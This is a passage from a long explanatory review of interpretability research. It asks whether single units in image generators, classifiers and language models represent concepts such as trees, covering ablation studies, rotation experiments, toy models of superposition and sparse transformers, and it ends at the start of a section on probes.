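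1. Set the dial of the unit with the highest IoU for trees to 1, and the others in proportion to their own IoU.
2. Sample pictures and positions. Half of the positions have a tree, and the other half have none but would gain one if every unit were forced on.
3. Shift all the dials slightly in the direction that increases the average causal effect, minus a penalty λ‖α‖₂, where ‖α‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared dials.
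4. Repeat, then keep the 20 units with the highest dials and ignore the rest.

Bau and colleagues fixed the number of units at 20 so that they could compare objects and generators on equal terms, so it is not an estimate of how many units a tree needs. The penalty they added to keep the set small is lower when the same total is spread over more dials. One dial at 1 gives a penalty of 1, while four dials at 0.25 give a penalty of 0.5. The search may therefore return several units where fewer would have done, so Bau and colleagues' statement that objects tend to depend on more than one unit needs other evidence.

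Switching off larger and larger sets of tree units in the church generator made the trees shrink and thin out, while the buildings stayed. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units in layer 4 with the highest IoU for trees, without the search, and switched them all off. Over 10,000 pictures, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. That is a large effect for 4% of the layer's units, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so unit 365 alone can hardly be the generator's whole representation of trees.

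Where a tree disappeared, the generator drew the walls and windows that the tree would have hidden. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator had already computed what was behind the tree. But the later layers could also have filled the gap afterwards by extending the wall from the positions around it. Either way, the units affect whether a tree appears at that spot, and the rest of the scene stays coherent.

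Another experiment on the same kind of generator makes it less likely that the trees vanished merely because the generator was damaged. Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units that seemed to cause ugly distortions, and a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures fell from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so a generator can lose 20 units with almost no change in the overall quality of its pictures.

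### Objects that resist removal and insertion

Trees were fairly easy to remove. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. How easily an object can be removed also depends on the scene. Windows mostly vanished from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes, the generator replaced windows with similar-looking things such as paintings.

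Bau and colleagues suspect that some objects are hard to remove because the generator has learned that certain rooms must have them. Conference rooms need chairs, for example, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. A simpler explanation is that common objects have more units. In the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 matched sofas, and in the dining-room generator, 31 units in layer 3 matched tables or parts of tables. Switching off 20 units would leave at least 45 of the sofa units and 11 of the table units on. Switching off all the matching units would help distinguish the two explanations, because the sofas should then disappear if the second is right.

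A generator can also draw an object when the unit for that object is inactive. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues found a window unit in a kitchen generator whose peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But the generator often drew large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units must be able to produce them.

Bau and colleagues forced on 20 door units in the church generator, setting them to the same fixed values at one position at a time. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, style and angle suited the wall. It worked especially well on windows and brickwork. In the sky or on a tree, it had no visible effect. The signal from the door units grew through the later layers until layer 12, and its effect on the final layers was larger near buildings than near trees or sky.

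Switching on the door units therefore encourages the generator to draw a door, but doesn't insert a stored picture of one. Whether a door appears, and what it looks like, also depends on the surroundings and on computation in later layers. This is good evidence that the units represent something more general than a fixed pattern of pixels. It also means that part of what the generator has learned about doors, including where they belong, is stored outside those 20 units.

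### "Tree" or "green thing"

Donald Hobson suspected that unit 365, the one in Wentworth's example, marked green things, and Wentworth replied that adversarial training would have exposed such a confusion. But the generator's adversary receives only finished pictures. If unit 365 represented "green" and other units supplied trunks, branches and leafy outlines, the pictures would be just as convincing. Adversarial training therefore pushes the generator as a whole to get trees right, but doesn't push any single unit to represent "tree".

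The label "tree" also doesn't establish that a unit detects trees rather than anything green. If trees cover 12% of the generated pixels and lawns 6%, a unit that is active wherever something is green would have an IoU of 12/18, or 0.67, for trees and 6/18, or 0.33, for grass. Network dissection would label it "tree" with a far higher score than any of the published examples. The generator's separate grass unit is weak evidence against Hobson's suspicion. It shows that the generator can handle grass separately from trees, but a layer could easily have both a grass unit and a green unit.

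The interventions are more informative. When Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 tree units, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. If the units only carried greenness, the trees should have stayed and changed colour. When they forced tree units on at new positions, the generator produced trees that varied to suit their surroundings. "Green thing" therefore describes the set poorly, though it could still be right for unit 365 by itself. Neither result rules out "foliage" for the set, because most trees in photographs of churches are in leaf.

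An experiment to decide between the three descriptions would need pictures for which they predict different results. The church generator learned from 1.26 million photographs, so it should be able to produce bare winter trees, lawns and ivy on walls. A researcher could sort a large sample of its pictures into these cases and compare the results with each prediction.

| Test | If the unit means "tree" | If it means "green" | If it means "foliage" |
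|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at a bare winter tree | High | Low | Low |
| Activation at a lawn | Low | High | Low |
| Activation at ivy on a wall | Low | High | High |
| Switched off at a leafy tree | The whole tree goes | The tree changes colour | A bare tree remains |
| Switched on in front of a wall | A whole tree appears | The wall turns green | Leaves appear without a trunk |

The last two tests could mislead because the later layers, which fit doors to their buildings, might also add a trunk beneath inserted leaves or remove one that has lost its leaves. The activation tests don't have this problem, but they don't measure the unit's effect, so evidence for "tree" would have to come from both kinds of test. The researcher should also run the tests on unit 365 alone and then on the set of 20, since the results could differ. If the single unit meant "foliage" while the set meant "tree",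 that would be consistent with Wentworth's claim about a simple embedding but not with the popular version with one neuron.

### Whether selective units matter in classifiers

A classifier outputs a label, so researchers measure a unit's effect by how many photographs the network gets wrong without it. Early results suggested that the units with clear meanings were not the important ones. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) measured each unit's selectivity as (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for leopards and 2 for everything else scores 4/8 = 0.5, and one that responds only to leopards scores 1.

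Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one at a time in three networks, which recognized handwritten digits, small photographs and the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to how much switching it off reduced performance (a correlation of 0.095). In the network for small photographs, switching off more selective units tended to reduce performance less (−0.428). The researchers also found that networks that depended heavily on a few units tended to do worse on new pictures. They concluded that selective units may not be necessary for good performance.

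This is only indirect evidence about tree units, because the index measures selectivity for the classes that a network has to name. Morcos and colleagues did not study selectivity for other features. In a network that names scenes, a perfect tree unit would respond to forests, parks, orchards and ski resorts, so it would get a low score. Morcos and colleagues also measured the damage over all classes together, which hardly shows harm to a few classes.

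*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to name 365 kinds of place, switching off a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Switching off a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 classes, a 50-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.14 points, so Morcos and colleagues' measure could not have detected it.

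For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Chance accounts for part of this, because the worst result among 365 classes will look bad after almost any change. To control for chance, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer, and this did less damage to the worst-hit classes than removing single units. Within this network, more selective units mattered more to some class, even though they mattered less overall. The averages in the two studies agree, but the researchers differ over whether an average is the right measure.

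Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a unit's meaning predicts its function. They trained a simple classifier on three copies of the network to predict, from how well a unit matched each labelled concept, which of the 365 classes would lose the most accuracy if that unit were switched off. On two other copies, the classifier was right 38.67% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. The labels from network dissection therefore help predict what units do, although most of the classifier's predictions were wrong.

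### Removing sets of units

Freiesleben thought these effects were small. He estimated that the typical loss in class accuracy was about 8%, and considered the 50% loss for waterfalls an extreme case. He therefore inferred that even removing all 37 of the ResNet's airplane units would probably have little effect on its ability to detect airplanes.

Two sets of results suggest that that inference is wrong to assume small effects stay small when combined. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by 28 points on average, and when they removed ten, it fell by more than 40. Removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested how well VGG-16, a larger scene classifier, could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, in a balanced test where guessing would score 50%.

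| Units removed from the last convolutional layer (of 512) | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

Four units, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, account for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing when it identifies ski resorts, and 20 units account for nearly nine tenths. Removing the 20 barely changed accuracy over all 365 classes, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern holds across the other classes too. Removing each class's own 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on the training photographs and measured the drop in accuracy on others, so the result isn't an accident of the photographs used to choose the units.

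These numbers are strong evidence against Freiesleben's view that the effects are small. They also remove most of the reason for believing his airplane prediction, though they don't test it, since it concerns an object in a different network. They are weaker evidence against his main thesis, that single units don't store human concepts. It took switching off 20 units to bring the network near chance on a class, and none of the four most important is a "ski resort" unit. Together they provide evidence that later layers use to classify the scene as a ski resort.

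The result shows that this classifier relies on its tree unit to recognize ski resorts, but a unit that detects only snowy conifers would produce the same result. If the unit detects trees in general, switching it off should also reduce accuracy on other scenes with trees, such as orchards and parks, in proportion to how much trees distinguish them from similar places. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes match labelled concepts better than units important to one class or none, as we would expect if many scenes share the same object detectors.

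The same study also weakens the complaint about low IoU scores. One unit in VGG-16 scored only 0.09 for airplanes, yet a threshold on its peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on ImageNet photographs that the network had never seen. IoU measures how well the unit outlines an airplane, and a unit can do that badly but still reliably indicate that one is present.

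Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that redundancy between units may explain why earlier single-unit ablation studies disagreed. They also point out, there and in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with it. Ablation can therefore show whether the finished network uses the unit, but not whether a network trained without it would have done equally well. To test that, researchers have to control selectivity during training.

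Removing whole groups of similar units reduces the problem of redundancy. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) reports such tests on units that respond more to faces than to other things. How strongly images activated these units predicted the damage to recognition when the units were silenced (a correlation of −0.61). Silencing only the face units in the first five layers sharply reduced the sixth layer's response to faces, so the face units in successive layers appear to depend on one another.

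### Interventions in diffusion generators

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, usually guided by a written prompt. *SharedSAE* (2026) explains that their internal representations change from one denoising step to the next as well as from layer to layer. This complicates the search for a tree unit, because a unit that tracks trees at an early step might track something else later. Finding a match would also be less surprising than in the church generator, which never received the word "tree", because text-to-image models learn from captions that contain it.

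Much of the work on these models aims at concept erasure, which means changing a trained generator so that it no longer draws a particular thing. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to locate the parts of the generator responsible for a concept. Two methods, ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All, compare how much individual weights contribute with and without the concept in the prompt, and delete the most responsive ones. Another, NeurErase, finds units in the layers that connect the prompt to the picture and switches them off during the early denoising steps. Other researchers narrow a concept down only to a whole block of layers. Li and colleagues' own method uses "Unit Neuron" to mean an entire linear module with its full table of weights, so results about a "Unit Neuron" don't show whether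 a single unit represents a concept such as trees.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives some evidence against single units for cats. It compares several ways of altering the weights that connect the prompt to the picture. Each neuron's weights in these layers form a vector with a length and a direction. Rotating all the vectors in a layer together by a small amount clearly changed what the model drew for "cat", while rotating each one independently spoiled the pictures in general. The researchers conclude that the directions carry a concept more than the lengths do, and that the angles between the neurons' vectors matter for overall quality. But the joint rotation alters every neuron in the layer at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few of them matter more to cats than the rest.

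Other researchers have worked with learned features instead of units. These features are the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that Surkov and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to four blocks of the image generator SDXL-Turbo. Each feature has an activation at every position in the picture, so it can be mapped much like unit 365. *SAeUron* (2025) uses features to remove concepts from the generator Stable Diffusion. It selects the features most specific to a concept, multiplies their activations by a negative number and leaves the other features unchanged.

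Multiplying a feature by a negative number is a stronger intervention than ablation. Setting the feature to zero removes its contribution, while a negative multiplier pushes the model away from the concept and might also overcome signals carried by other features. If the concept then disappears, the features can suppress it, but the model may not have depended on them alone. Bau and colleagues only set the church generator's tree units to zero, which makes the surviving half of the tree area easier to interpret.

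*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a single learned feature can control part of a picture. For a request such as "red dress", the method finds a feature that responds most strongly to image patches fitting the description, then adds that feature's direction to the model's activations within the outline of the dress. The test included 1,000 cases covering 100 targets. When the strength of the added direction was set to the best value for each case, one feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement produced by a direction calculated from paired pictures with and without the change.

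The targets were properties such as colour, material and texture, so the result concerns making a dress red rather than making a tree appear. Xu and colleagues also stress that a feature with an obvious meaning may not control the picture. In one example, doubling the strength of the intervention made the dress no redder but nearly doubled the changes outside it.

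## Experiments on why a concept ends up in one neuron or in many

Switching off a tree unit shows whether a trained network uses it, but not why training made that unit respond to trees. Single units may not be special. If a layer contains information about trees, dogs and cars, almost any weighted combination of its units might match something people have a word for. Researchers would then find objects in single units only because they look there. Zhou and colleagues tested this idea by rotating a layer of a classifier.

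### Rotating a layer

Zhou and colleagues compared two hypotheses. If interpretability is a general property of the layer, a typical direction should match a labelled concept about as well as a single unit does. If training produces special axes that line up with concepts, single units should match concepts better than other directions do. They treated the first hypothesis as the default because earlier researchers had found no difference between single units and random combinations of units.

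The test used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to name scenes. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 activations at each position, which replaced them with 256 random combinations of the originals. This loses no information, because the reverse rotation recovers the original activations exactly. They then ran network dissection on the new "units" and found that the number of different concepts with at least one detector was 80% lower than before. Partial rotations reduced the number by less. Ten more rotations each of a network trained on scenes and a network trained on objects also lowered it.

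So typical directions in this layer are much harder to interpret than its units, which counts against the default hypothesis. But the experiment compared units only with random directions, each of which mixes all 256 units, so a carefully chosen direction could still match trees better than any unit does. Zhou and colleagues also noticed that some rotated combinations looked like concept detectors. The image patches that most activated one of them consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset it overlapped with heads less than a single unit did. Earlier researchers may have missed this difference between units and combinations because they looked only at the strongest responses.

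Zhou and colleagues then checked whether the upper layers need the special axes. They froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy on 365 kinds of scene rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. The similar results make sense because the first retrained layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can learn to reverse the rotation. Two networks can therefore perform equally well even if one is far easier for people to interpret. The experiment doesn't show that the lower layers could have learned as well without aligned units, since they had finished training before the rotation.

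### How training conditions change the result

If good performance doesn't require concepts to align with single neurons, this alignment might depend on details of training. Zhou and colleagues varied several of these details in AlexNet scene classifiers.

| Change | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights (three repeats) | About 50.0% | Similar number |
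| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation added | 50.5% | Far fewer |
| Last convolutional layer widened from 256 to 768 units | Within about half a point of the standard network | Many more |

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step. Batch normalisation adjusts each unit's activations to a common average and spread. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this adjustment makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, which would have the same effect as their random rotation, but they didn't test that explanation.

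Batch normalisation doesn't always prevent object units from forming. ResNets use it too, and the ResNet in this study had more distinct detectors than any other type of network tested. But its last layer is very wide, and the share of units that added a new concept was highest in VGG, which in its original form has no batch normalisation. So batch normalisation may still lower the chance that any one unit is a detector.

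The width experiment suggests that some concepts don't get their own unit because the layer has too few. But Zhou and colleagues also removed the layers between the widened layer and the output, so width wasn't the only change. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Either AlexNet couldn't separate more concepts, or naming scenes doesn't require more.

The training task also matters. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet from scratch to write captions for photographs, and many object detectors appeared, although the network never received a list of object categories. They also took a network trained to name objects and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. Of those 117, 96 moved to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour. One of the 117 changed from detecting white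 dogs to detecting waterfalls, and for a while its best labels were "white" and "crystalline". So which unit ends up detecting a concept depends partly on what the unit detected before. Even in ordinary training, two units first detected roads, and later one detected cars and the other airplanes.

### Penalising and rewarding selectivity

To find out whether a network can learn to do without selective units, Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity during training. They took the selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues had used, which is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class, and included its average in the quantity that training minimises:

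loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Selectivity is averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't get more weight. A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. With α at −1, for example, a network with an average selectivity of 0.35 gets a penalty of 0.35.

Penalising selectivity improved the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The network normally reached an accuracy of 51.57% with an average selectivity of 0.35. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to about its normal level. The penalty did not improve the accuracy of a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, another set of small photographs, but it could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only two percentage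 points.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α that Leavitt and Morcos tried. At an α of 5, the ResNet18's accuracy was only about 25%. They also checked whether the reward had simply silenced units. Even after accuracy had dropped noticeably, most units were still active for at least 80% of the pictures.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to other directions, as a rotation would. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective direction they could find. The selectivity of that direction also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed some selectivity rather than only moving it. However, it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where Zhou and colleagues found most object detectors. In those layers, the penalty may have done little more than change which directions carry the classes.

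These results show that networks can classify pictures well with much less class selectivity than they normally develop. They are weaker evidence about tree units, which have low class selectivity in a network that classifies scenes, so the penalty would barely affect them. The penalty might even make tree units more common, because it favours features that many classes share. A direct test, which Leavitt and Morcos did not try, would penalise units for matching labelled regions of trees.

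### A toy model of superposition

Neither study explains what a network gains by spreading a concept over several units. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in networks small enough to understand completely.

Their data are lists of numbers, one for each of n invented concepts. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list x into a layer h with only m units, where m is less than n, and then tries to restore it:

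h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each concept has its own column in the table of weights W, and that column is the concept's direction in the layer. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each concept out along the direction in which it stored it. The numbers in b are adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative results with 0. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

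where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i, which sets how much an error about it costs.

Without the ReLU, this network does best by storing the m most important concepts at right angles and ignoring the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. When Elhage and colleagues gave a two-unit layer five concepts that were always present, the layer stored only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

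### Three concepts in two units

Suppose a network has two units to represent three concepts, trees, dogs and cars, each either absent or present at strength 1. With only two units, the three concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, but they can be 120 degrees apart. In one such arrangement, a tree gives the two units activations of 0.87 and 0.5, a dog gives −0.87 and 0.5, and a car gives 0 and −1. When several concepts are present, their activations add up. To read out "tree", the network multiplies the first activation by 0.87 and the second by 0.5, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with 0.

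| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum for "tree" | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Dog and car | −0.87 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Tree and dog | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one thing is present, the output is exactly right. A dog alone makes the sum for "tree" negative, but the ReLU sets it to zero, which is why the network needs the ReLU to benefit from superposition. With a tree and a dog together, the network outputs both at half strength, and with all three things present it outputs zero for each.

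Whether the triangle is worthwhile depends on how often the concepts occur together. The alternative is to give trees and dogs a unit each and always guess the average for cars. If each concept is present with probability p, independently of the others, and all three are equally important, the average squared error of this alternative is p(1 − p). The triangle has a squared error of 0.5 when two concepts are present and 3 when all three are, which gives an average of 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. When each concept is present 1% of the time, the alternative's average error is 0.0099 and the triangle's is about 0.00015, which is about 65 times smaller. When each is present half of the time, the alternative's is 0.25 and the triangle's is 0.56. The two are equal when p is one third.

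Each unit in the triangle looks polysemantic. The second unit has the same activation, 0.5, for trees and for dogs, so a researcher who examined only that unit would search unsuccessfully for something the two have in common. The first unit's activation rises for trees and falls for dogs. Yet trees have a definite direction, and the network uses it to identify them without error whenever they appear alone.

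A network can give trees their own unit if trees are important enough. Suppose that errors about trees count I times as much as errors about dogs or cars. The network could put trees on one unit, and dogs and cars at 1 and −1 on the other. This arrangement fails only when a dog and a car appear together, and its average error is 2p². The triangle's average error is about (1 + I/2)p² when the concepts are rare, so trees should get their own unit once I is greater than about 2. A trained network can also distort the triangle so that dogs and cars interfere less with trees, which would raise this threshold.

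Elhage and colleagues found sharp switches of this kind. As they changed sparsity and importance, a concept jumped between having no direction, sharing space with others and having a dimension to itself. When they made one of the five concepts in a pentagon more common, the others moved away from it. The network stopped representing that concept when it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports the same tendency in networks with 1,000 concepts. More frequent concepts were better represented, and most concepts were either almost fully represented or not represented at all.

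*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats all concepts as equally important. The directions for different concepts can stay at right angles as long as a layer represents no more concepts than it has units. Beyond that number, the directions have to overlap, and some concepts may still be left out. If a search finds no tree unit, it could therefore be because trees share their units with other things or because the layer doesn't represent trees.

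Real concepts don't occur independently. Trees often appear with grass but rarely with sofas. In the toy model, concepts that occur together tend to get directions at right angles, and concepts that exclude each other tend to get opposite directions. If there isn't enough room for two concepts that always occur together, the network may store only their sum. A layer short of space might then have a single direction for "trees and grass" instead of one for each. Donald Hobson suspected something similar about the church generator's tree unit.

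### Why some layers favour single units

Like the residual stream of a language model, the small layer in the first toy model has no activation function, so rotating all its directions together leaves every output unchanged.

An activation function applied to each unit separately removes this freedom. Suppose a layer with two units represents only trees and dogs, and a ReLU acts on each unit. If a tree is (1, 0) and a dog is (0, 1), both pass through unchanged, and a scene with both gives (1, 1). Now rotate the directions by 45 degrees, so that a tree is (0.71, 0.71) and a dog is (−0.71, 0.71). The ReLU sets the dog's negative value to zero, which leaves (0, 0.71). After the ReLU, a tree and a dog together give (0, 1.41), but so does a dog alone at twice the strength, so the layer's output is the same for both. Training can avoid such losses by giving each concept its own unit.

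Elhage and colleagues say that a layer like this has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture singles out the axes that correspond to units. The convolutional layers in which researchers found tree units have a privileged basis, as do the MLP blocks of language models. This doesn't guarantee that concepts align with single units, because superposition works against alignment. Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the small layer, gave it five units and ten concepts of decreasing importance, then trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss.

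| How often each concept is present | What the five units represent |
|---|---|
| At least 50% of the time | One concept each |
| 20% to 50% | One concept each for three units, with three more concepts shared by the other two |
| 5% to 8% | Eight concepts, and every unit takes part in several |
| 4% or less | All ten concepts, each as a different pair of units |

In the last row, the network represents each concept with a pair of units. Five units form exactly ten pairs, one for each concept. Searching one unit at a time would find none that represents a single concept, but searching through pairs would find every concept.

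The ReLU's only useful effect in this model is to constrain the code, and the trained network avoids this constraint where possible. Elhage and colleagues therefore set another task that requires the ReLU, computing the absolute values of 100 numbers with 40 units. When each number was non-zero at least 30% of the time, each unit handled a single number. At 3%, most units still did, but a few each handled many of the less important numbers. At 0.1%, every unit was highly polysemantic.

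In between, many units had a large weight for one main concept and small weights for others. The strongest activations of such a unit nearly all come from its main concept, while weaker ones come from a mixture of concepts. That would explain why the Monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues examined looked convincing at its highest activations but unreliable at lower ones.

If real networks follow the same pattern, a classifier of outdoor scenes is a good place to find a tree unit, because trees are common there and help distinguish scenes. A rare concept, such as a particular species of tree, would more often share its units with other concepts. Elhage and colleagues say it's very unclear how much of their toy model carries over to real networks.

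### How many concepts fit in a layer

A layer with n units has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If each direction represents a concept, the overlap between two directions is the value the network would compute for one concept, before any ReLU, if only the other were present at strength 1. A standard calculation with random directions shows that a layer can have at least e^(nε²/4) directions with every pairwise overlap below ε. For an ε of 0.3, that is about 100,000 directions with 512 units and about 10²⁰ with 2,048 units.

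*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for constructing such directions so that no two overlap by more than 2/√n + 1/n, which is about 0.045 for n = 2,048. These small overlaps can add up. If 100 other concepts are present, each with an overlap of 0.045 that is equally likely to raise or lower the reading for trees, that reading will typically be wrong by about 0.45. The extra room is therefore useful only if few of the stored concepts are present at once.

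A network can also store more concepts than it can compute with. Mack and colleagues cite theoretical work by Adler and Shavit (2026) that puts the limit for computation at roughly n² concepts for n units, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 2,048 units, that is about 4.2 million concepts, far below the 10²⁰ directions available for storage but still about 2,000 times the number of units.

### Compressing a network with known units

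Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested the same idea on units that had formed during training on text, rather than on the toy model's invented concepts. They trained a small language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP block had 8,192 units, but only the eight most active ones could affect the output for each token. Many of the units had clear meanings, such as loud noises, verbs of planning or the moral at the end of a story.

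They then trained an ordinary block with 1,024 units, an eighth as many, to produce the same output as one of these blocks when given the same input. Each original unit's influence was fairly concentrated, with 80% of it falling on about 20 new units. But each new unit represented many original ones, and about 150 of them made up 80% of what it represented. One new unit combined parts of the body, expressions of time and two unrelated patterns of grammar. Superposition predicts this mixing when a layer has too few units for its concepts.

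Original units that were often active together also tended to end up in the same new units. In the toy model, concepts that occur together get separate directions if possible, but lie side by side if space is short. The new network had an eighth as many units, so it may have been short of space, and the results needn't conflict. The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic units in a language model, but because the researchers built the sparse network first, it doesn't show that ordinary language models contain a compressed version of one.

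Polysemantic units can have causes other than superposition. *MonoQPM* (2026) starts from a type of image classifier whose structure prevents superposition in its final features, but some of those features still respond to several concepts. The method separates these concepts by clustering the images.

### Networks trained towards one concept per unit

If a shortage of space causes polysemantic units, a network with more units, but fewer active at once, should have units with clearer meanings. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by having a language model describe each of 100 units from the text that activated it most, then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. Random guesses would be right half the time. The language model's guesses were right 86.6% of the time for a sparse network of this kind, and 60.5% of the time for an ordinary network that predicted text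 equally well. For an ordinary network with as many units as the sparse one, they were right 66.7% of the time, so limiting how many units were active at once mattered more than adding units.

The test passages favoured strong activations, so the score may overstate how well the descriptions fit weaker ones. The clearer network also had eight times as many MLP units as the ordinary network that performed equally well. Across the 35 networks the researchers trained, reducing the number of active units from 64 to 8 required a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep performance constant.

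Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections between units instead (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained language models on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They tightened the limit gradually until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each unit can then exchange information with only a few others, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many units.

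Gao and colleagues gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components that could still do it when every other component was fixed at its average activation. These sets had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the sets found in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Ablating the components in a set badly damaged performance on the task, which showed that the model depended on them.

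The quotation task needed only 12 components. One unit was active for opening quotation marks of either kind. Another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it stored two concepts in opposite directions, as the toy model does with concepts that exclude each other. When Gao and colleagues checked the components on all the training text, some but not all represented only one thing. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, though less than in ordinary models.

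In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero, had a language model write a short rule for when this affected the network's predictions, and tested the rule on new text. In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the non-zero weights had a rule that held up reliably, and in another sparse model 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity made individual weights easier to explain, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no simple explanation.

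Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability. With a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger without adding non-zero weights improves both interpretability and prediction. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that it remains difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

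Mack and colleagues found a method that works with directions and takes less compute. Before each MLP block, their model has to express its activations as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed list. The largest version has 1.3 billion weights, and they estimate that training it takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability. A formula sets the directions before training, so the model learns only how to use them. Even so, many of them came to represent recognizable concepts. Zhou and colleagues' rotation experiment showed that concepts line up with some axes more than others. This result suggests that engineers can choose those axes, because concepts line up with whichever directions the architecture forces the network to use sparingly. Most of Mack and colleagues' directions had one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative, so a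 single axis often represented two concepts.

These drawbacks might come from the particular methods rather than from one-concept units themselves. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the evidence as unsettled, citing one study in which making units less specific improved performance and another in which models with more specific units were more capable. Some sparsity may also arise without special training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests that recent changes in the design of language models already favour sparse activations in their MLP blocks, which would make single units there more useful to examine.

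## Finding concepts in language models: single neurons, small sets and directions

In an image, a researcher can compare where a unit is active with the region where people see a tree. Text has no such region, so the researcher needs passages in which someone has marked the words that concern trees. To check whether a layer's activations distinguish those words from others, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a word is marked.

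### How a probe works

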